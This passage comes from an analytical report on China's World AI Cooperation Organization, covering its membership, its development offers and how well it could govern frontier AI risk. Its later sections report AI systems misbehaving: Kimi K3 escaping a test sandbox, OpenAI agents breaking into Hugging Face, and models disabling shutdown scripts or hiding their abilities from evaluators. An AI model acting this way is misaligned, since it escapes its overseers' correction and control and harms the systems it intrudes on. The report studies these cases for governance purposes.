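WAICO and the EU AI Act are at opposite ends of the paper's scale. In its comparison of orientation and breadth, only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration and not an organisation, are open to everyone and put sovereignty and development first. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies makes development its central concern. The paper concludes that a second centre of AI governance is forming, and that WAICO will most likely act as a caucus where developing countries agree on positions.

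The gap is real but narrower than the map suggests. The index adds three scores and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1.0, not zero. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1.0. WAICO is one point from that balanced score, and the EU AI Act is three points away. UNESCO also admits any state, and its recommendation is half a point from China's 2023 initiative, a difference of one scoring step on one principle. If the coders had read one passage of the UNESCO text differently, it might have joined the two entries in that corner of the map.

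Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether other coders would give the same scores. They also compared WAICO's founding statement, which is naturally full of broad promises, with negotiated legal texts. An independent recoding would be useful, partly because Tsinghua is a state university, where researchers may have an incentive to find that China has identified a real gap.

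They do answer the objection that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership, already works on the digital divide. They regard it as a technical agency, whereas WAICO would govern AI in general. That distinction is formally correct, but WAICO's training and matching services closely resemble a technical agency's work.

The formalisation score is already out of date. The July agreement provides for a Secretariat, contributions, voting rules and an admission procedure, so WAICO would now get four or five points on paper, about the same as the OECD principles.

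### Who joined and who stayed out

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that can now be checked against the list of signatories. They expected that WAICO's members would mainly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and that the agreement would set no political condition on joining. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020 around human rights and democratic values.

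Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, a study guide for India's civil-service exam, lists all 29 original signatories, including China. The list matches the regional count AsiaOne reported. With the eight later signatories, 37 of the 38 founding members are known by name.

The prediction about developing countries holds. None of the 37 signatories belongs to the EU or the G7, and 29 of them, not counting China, are members of the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN. But the Group of 77 has 134 members including China, so almost four fifths of it has not signed. India is the only one of the five founding BRICS countries that has not signed. Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines are not among the named signatories either, nor is Thailand, whose leader congratulated China on the signing.

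In Africa, governments that had already thought about AI seem to have been more willing to sign the WAICO agreement, so lack of an alternative doesn't explain who signed there. Okolo and Raji list thirteen African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Six of them have signed, compared with seven of the African Union's other 42 members, though these numbers are small.

Developing Telecoms, a trade publication, reports that the agreement opens participation to countries regardless of their values or system of government. This was predictable, since China had been promoting open participation for a year. The Council must still approve each new applicant, so politics could affect who is admitted.

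Only three of the 37 signatories (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to GPAI, which also lists Malaysia as an invited member. A random sample of 37 of the UN's 193 members would include about five of GPAI's 28 member countries, so three is slightly fewer than chance would give. GPAI also has only about seven middle-income members (Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey), and three of them signed.

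Guey and colleagues expected a low overlap in membership between the Western-led GPAI and the Chinese-led WAICO to mean that states were choosing sides. The better explanation is that GPAI never had many developing countries as members. Michael Caster, writing for CEIAS, calls Serbia's membership of WAICO a wake-up call for Europe, but Serbia has not left GPAI to join WAICO. Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan are "major non-NATO allies" of the United States, a formal status that eases military cooperation.

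### What a signature is worth

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had neither endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI nor backed the institutions it proposed. He was right at the time, since no country had formally announced it would join WAICO, but the first 29 countries signed eight weeks later. Basu also judged that developing countries were unlikely to adopt China's state-centred norms wholesale, and the signings are little evidence for or against that judgement.

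Signing commits a government to little. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to the July ceremony, which suggests some enthusiasm. Viet Nam signed two weeks later through its chargé d'affaires in Beijing, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Ratification is a bigger commitment because members owe annual contributions, and by late November only China and Russia had publicly moved to ratify. The delay may just reflect slow parliaments, but for now the coalition consists mostly of governments that have only promised to consider joining.

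Adopting Chinese norms would be a further step, which a country could take without joining WAICO. So far, developing countries appear to be borrowing from several places rather than following Beijing's lead. Okolo and Raji find that the African Union's 2024 strategy shares some language with the EU AI Act, includes a commitment to human rights, and adds risks that matter especially in Africa, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water. The strategy also treats the use of AI to undermine democracy as a risk. Kenya, which signed in Shanghai, has a bill before parliament that lists privacy and accountability among its principles.

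Ethiopia gave typically modest reasons for joining the World AI Cooperation Organization. Addamah (2026), in *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*, reports that the country's innovation ministry cited its growing commitment to AI and stronger partnerships in the digital sector. Sovereignty and Western dominance are not among the reasons he reports.

### A seat at the table, or a new supplier

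Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad, thinks developing countries should take the invitation seriously. He argues in Asia Times (2026) that countries used to following other people's AI rules now have a chance to help write some, even if China's interests shape the result. But he also calls the launch fairly conventional great-power technology diplomacy, and wants to see the training and technology arrive before he gives China credit for them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a brief from the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad (ISSI), argues that a few advanced states should not dominate AI governance.

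A vote in the Council gives members a say that they lack in the G7 or the OECD. But they already have a vote in the UN General Assembly and a place in the Global Dialogue, so a WAICO seat is worth more than those only if the Council decides something that matters. A new organisation in Shanghai also adds to the number of meetings, and Yao notes a warning from the UN's expert advisers that poorer countries lack trained negotiators and find it expensive to attend so many.

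Others fear that developing countries will become dependent on foreign AI suppliers. Okolo and Raji describe countries that must adopt AI designed for someone else's conditions as living under a contemporary form of "technological colonialism". They mainly criticize Western companies, but their argument applies to suppliers from any country. Yao's team cites a warning from the UN's trade and development body that developing countries could end up providing raw data and then paying for the intelligence that others make from it. The team is concerned with Western platforms, but the Indian institute MP-IDSA pointed out that China's partners also supply China with data.

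DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council in Washington, explains in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* how dependence on Chinese technology builds up. Chinese companies increasingly sell networks, data centres, applications and governance frameworks as a bundle. A government that buys one layer has a reason to buy the next from the same supplier, because the parts work together, and each purchase makes it more expensive to switch suppliers. DFRLab also finds that governments are becoming more aware of this, and advises democracies to compete with better offers instead of fighting China in every forum. The report names Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Viet Nam and Cuba among the states that align with China on AI governance, yet neither Saudi Arabia nor Nigeria appears among WAICO's named signatories, which suggests that even close partners choose what to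 join.

Malaysia shows that a country can gain some control over its AI and still depend on foreign suppliers. Yao's team calls it the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign" AI system covering every layer, but notes that a Malaysian company runs the system on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. A national laboratory has also adapted models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for local use. Malaysia controls its data and can keep the models whatever happens, which is better than renting a service from abroad, but it will have to buy new chips when the current ones wear out. Yao's team warns that countries which commit early to one technology system find it costly to switch, and says that cooperation should not create new forms of dependency. WAICO's members could reasonably hold China to that standard.

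### What China is offering

The 5,000 training and research places that Xi promised over five years come to 1,000 a year, or about seven for each of the Group of 77's 134 members. If China gave them only to the other 37 founding members of WAICO, each would get about 27 a year. Twenty-seven well-chosen officials could help a small country's AI ministry, but they would not meet its economy's need for engineers. Many of the people trained may also leave. Yao cites research that about a third of the computer science graduates African universities produce each year eventually move to work in richer countries. Training also helps less if graduates have no computing power at home.

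China has also promised cooperation centres for ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Most of the Arab League's members have not signed the WAICO agreement, so the centres reach well beyond WAICO's membership. Some of the work is not new. Basu points to a BRICS centre that China set up in Shanghai in January 2025 and to a joint centre with Laos. This supports Veronika Blablová's view, in her comment for CEIAS, that WAICO mostly gathers projects that China already runs with individual countries into one institution. That could still help a government that lacks the staff to negotiate each project separately, but the benefit is harder to credit while WAICO's budget and project list are not public.

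The offer addresses some of the Fudan team's six divides more than others. Open Chinese models already do much to ease the shortage of algorithms, and local developers can retrain them for neglected languages, but anyone can download them without WAICO. The training promised in Shanghai addresses skills on a small scale. Like the promised centres and weather-warning system, it does little about electricity, internet access or computing power, which are the expensive parts. Brazil alone plans to invest 23 billion reais, roughly $4 billion, in AI over four years.

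China would probably struggle to share much computing power with developing countries such as Zambia, even if it wanted to. It has plenty of electricity but makes too few advanced chips, and its own laboratories rent foreign hardware to train their best models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

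In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Guterres convened, also proposed a global fund to help countries pay for computing power, data, models and training. The fund would deal more directly with the shortage of computing power, the most expensive of these, and could let countries choose their suppliers. A health ministry in Lusaka would probably have more freedom with money from the fund than with a Chinese centre full of Chinese equipment. But the Chinese centre is more likely to open, because the fund needs donors and the United States, whose companies have the most computing power to give, opposes a larger UN role in AI.

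## Do the proposals address the risks of the most advanced AI?

Cheap models and training courses may help a health ministry, but they do little about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. People may use these models to break into computer networks or design weapons. A model may also act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop, which specialists call loss of control. Chinese officials now speak about both dangers, but the organisations they support would have few ways to address either.

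### The safety provisions

The Action Plan of July 2025 goes furthest. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that year's Shanghai conference, lists its main safety measures:

- risk assessments, with plans for emergency response;
- shared platforms for safety testing, with countries recognising each other's results;
- a global framework for sharing information about threats;
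- systems for tracing misuse;
- a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities;
- more research on safety and on how models reach their answers.

If Brazil recognised a Chinese laboratory's test of a model, the developer would not have to repeat the test in Brazil. This would make trade easier, but it would improve safety only if the tests were good. Concordia AI read the plan as strongly supporting joint testing and emergency protocols. However, China issued the plan in the conference's name, not directly as a central government document, and named no body to carry it out.

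WAICO is the natural body to address the risks of the most advanced AI, but its founding agreement does not assign it that task. When Li Qiang proposed the organisation, the official announcement listed innovation, closing the AI divide and coordinated governance as its three goals. The 2026 agreement adds a separate clause on dealing jointly with risks, so safety became somewhat more prominent in the intervening year. But of the functions listed in the agreement, only the general task of aligning members' rules and technical standards clearly serves safety.

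China may want WAICO to do more to set common tests and danger levels for AI. In September 2026 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which sets out the risks that Chinese developers and regulators should manage. The framework's principle on international cooperation names only one organisation, WAICO, which it calls an authoritative platform for work on AI safety. A day after the release, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry told reporters about the framework and repeated that China supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The committee's choice of WAICO may matter more here than the ministry's statement, because common tests and danger levels are technical standards.

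### What a working system would need

Suppose a developer trains a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. To prevent a dangerous release, governments would need to agree in advance on how much help a model may give, and outsiders would need to test the model before the developer published it. The developer would have to report any harm the model later caused. Inspectors would have to check that developers were honest about their tests, and somebody would need the power to halt a release or punish a breach.

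In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes an organisation that could do most of this. The blog published his post eight days after the Shanghai signing, and he uses WAICO's name for his organisation. Governments would first agree a framework treaty, then add protocols with firmer duties as consensus grew. Standing committees of specialists would write safety standards, and a separate facility would evaluate frontier models. He takes the idea of monitoring from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, verify designs and take environmental samples.

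| What is needed | Action Plan | WAICO agreement | UN Panel and Dialogue | Huang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leading developers | Absent | Absent | Absent, though companies may attend the Dialogue | Facility to evaluate frontier models |
| Agreed danger thresholds | Absent | Possible through common standards | Absent, though the Panel can review the evidence | Binding safety standards |
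| Incident reporting | Promised in part, as threat-information sharing | Absent | Absent | Reporting mechanism |
| Verification | Promised in part, as mutually recognised tests | Absent | Absent | Compliance monitoring |
| Enforcement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding decisions and coordinated enforcement |

Huang concedes that the IAEA's statute took many years to conclude and that its members often deadlock, so his version would probably arrive late for the models he worries about. He also borrows a lighter method from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, which requires states to notify it when they depart from its standards. He credits this openness with getting nearly all states to comply. WAICO's Council could try a similar rule with little legal difficulty.

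China's choice of a weaker organisation is understandable because China is the only signatory with AI developers near the frontier. Inspectors with real powers would have spent most of their time in Chinese laboratories.

Open-weight models partly solve the problem of access. Any competent institute can download one and test it without asking the developer, whereas the American companies' best models stay on their own servers. But once a model is released, anyone else can download it too, and the developer cannot recall it. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The Action Plan's guidelines for open-source communities would need to cover the period before release, when a developer can still hold a model back.

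China already has draft thresholds, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Their framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and AI research without human control. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. WAICO's members could start from this work, but the thresholds will only constrain developers if someone has the authority to enforce them.

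### How seriously does China take loss of control?

Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo both attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai and formed different impressions. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, such as keeping chatbots away from politically sensitive topics. In his reports with colleagues, he writes that most laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance and give little priority to loss of control. He expects China to reject proposals built around loss of control and to be more open to joint work against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

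Triolo calls Xi's safety remarks groundbreaking. One leading safety researcher joked at the conference that they "could have been written by me". Triolo also thinks foreigners who looked for a single Chinese safety institute were looking for the wrong thing, because China spreads safety work across laboratories, universities and standards bodies.

Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" attracted more attention than his other remarks. MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, quotes it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In the English summary of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi asks for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI that stays "always under human control", but the phrase MIRI quotes does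 not appear. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes this was the first time Xi had spoken of loss of control specifically in connection with AI, but she is not sure that he means the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do.

In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains the change by saying that Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and have taken more interest as the gap has closed. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the interest should last as long as Chinese models remain near the frontier.

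Successive versions of the safety framework support Triolo more than Graylin. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version said it could not rule out future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control. The 2026 version covers risks that also worry safety researchers in California. In it, TC260 describes reported cases of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that may outpace human control.

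But TC260 also makes innovation the "first priority", and it lists other countries' export controls among AI's safety risks, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but a useful preview of technical standards, and the same probably applies to this one.

Other parts of the Chinese system give loss of control a lower priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because loss of control seemed unlikely in the near term. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The study traces how a small group of scientists made safety a possible policy priority,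 though one that remained secondary to economic growth.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes a contest between Chinese officials who prioritise control and those who prioritise speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to protect the Party's command of information, while the economic ministries want adoption of AI agents and similar tools to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In her account, specialists in frontier risk have much less authority than either side. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering".

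Official language has kept changing since Graylin's visit. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI systems might form aims that conflict with what people expect of them, and that this could put humanity's survival at risk. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though the journal did not call for slowing AI development. Graylin's account no longer matches what senior officials write, but it probably still matches what regulators enforce, since Lee also finds that developers worry more about political content than about catastrophic risk.

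Chinese regulators have at least begun to write rules for frontier systems. In May 2026 they issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under these, developers must improve how they detect and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Developers may also commission outside safety assessments. But Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory, perhaps the country's most capable evaluator, could legally demand to see a competitor's model before release. If China's own evaluators lack that power, China could hardly offer it to WAICO.

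### The record of Chinese models and their makers

In the clearest public failure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. This shows that the model can evade some controls, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. American models have done worse outside the laboratory. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff then used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate because more restricted American models were less useful.

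Broader testing has had mixed results. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a modest priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Concordia AI, which runs a platform for monitoring frontier risks, reported in May 2026 that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These general trends do not by themselves show that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones.

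Companies' promises are a weaker guide. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first to sign the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which developers pledged to set danger thresholds and publish their plans for staying below them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. A domestic pledge had 22 signatories by July 2025, but the five newest were phone makers, a telecoms company and security companies, which do not build the most advanced models. The revised pledge dropped specific references to agents and robots, and DeepSeek was not among the signatories in that round.

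Some developers have since done more. By October 2026 Concordia AI had reported a new safety department at ByteDance, curbs on cyber attacks in Kimi and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems before everyone has the weights.

Laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls make this harder. Several argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because developers who are short of it cut corners. The argument has some merit, since testing an agent thoroughly means running it many times. But the developers are spending scarce chips on ever larger models, and nothing suggests that they would spend additional chips on tests. OpenAI has far more computing power, and its agents still escaped. Publishing test results takes almost no computing power, yet DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models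 for frontier risks and does not publish the findings. The argument would be stronger if a laboratory offered to open its tests to outsiders in return for the hardware to run them.

### Can a UN forum do this without the United States?

Governments at the UN Global Dialogue put capacity-building ahead of safety, unlike most non-government groups. Because governments decide what the UN does, the risks of the most advanced AI would be a low priority there even without US objections.

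There is demand for a UN role in AI safety. Lu points to a 2025 appeal in which more than 200 researchers and former heads of state urged the UN to set binding red lines for AI. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator runs, has proposed a framework for frontier risks with the UN at its centre. A 2025 editorial in Nature urged countries to join China's proposed organisation. Members would have a say over its standards but no power over frontier developers.

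Several of Graylin's contacts, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the IAEA and perhaps linked to the UN. He considers this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he found. But they endorsed a standard, not inspections, which are the IAEA's strength. A UN committee could write common tests without the United States, and American companies could use them voluntarily. Without inspections, outsiders would have to trust the results, which is difficult when some models hide their abilities from evaluators.

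Without Washington's agreement, no UN body could examine unreleased American models or require a company to report an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue had the power to demand an explanation. The UN can help define the danger and agree on how to measure it, but it cannot supervise the most advanced AI while the United States, which has the leading developers, refuses to take part.

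### Talks between Beijing and Washington

The United States and China have meanwhile agreed to discuss AI directly with each other. Trump's visit to China in May 2026 helped bring AI into what Fudan University (2026) calls a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government had explained which incidents the channel would cover or what information they would share.

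The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The difference in wording is harmless in itself, but an incident channel needs a shared vocabulary. Graylin suggests a common list of incident types, a standard form for reports and thresholds for urgency. He cites as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters while they remained rivals.

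Both governments would also have to decide who speaks for them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China on AI risks, and that China has a similar problem. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke suggests bypassing the bureaucracies with direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. Engineers would probably recognise a dangerous failure sooner than diplomats would, though their employers may not want to tell competitors about it.

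Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The short Chinese record adds little detail. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. WAICO and the new UN bodies could not have produced that understanding, because their mandates exclude military AI.

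The bilateral talks bring together the two governments with authority over most leading developers, which neither WAICO nor the UN process currently does. But they exclude all other countries, although China insists that every country should have a say in governing AI. If an escaped AI agent broke into a server in Nairobi or Jakarta, neither Kenya nor Indonesia would have a place on the incident channel.
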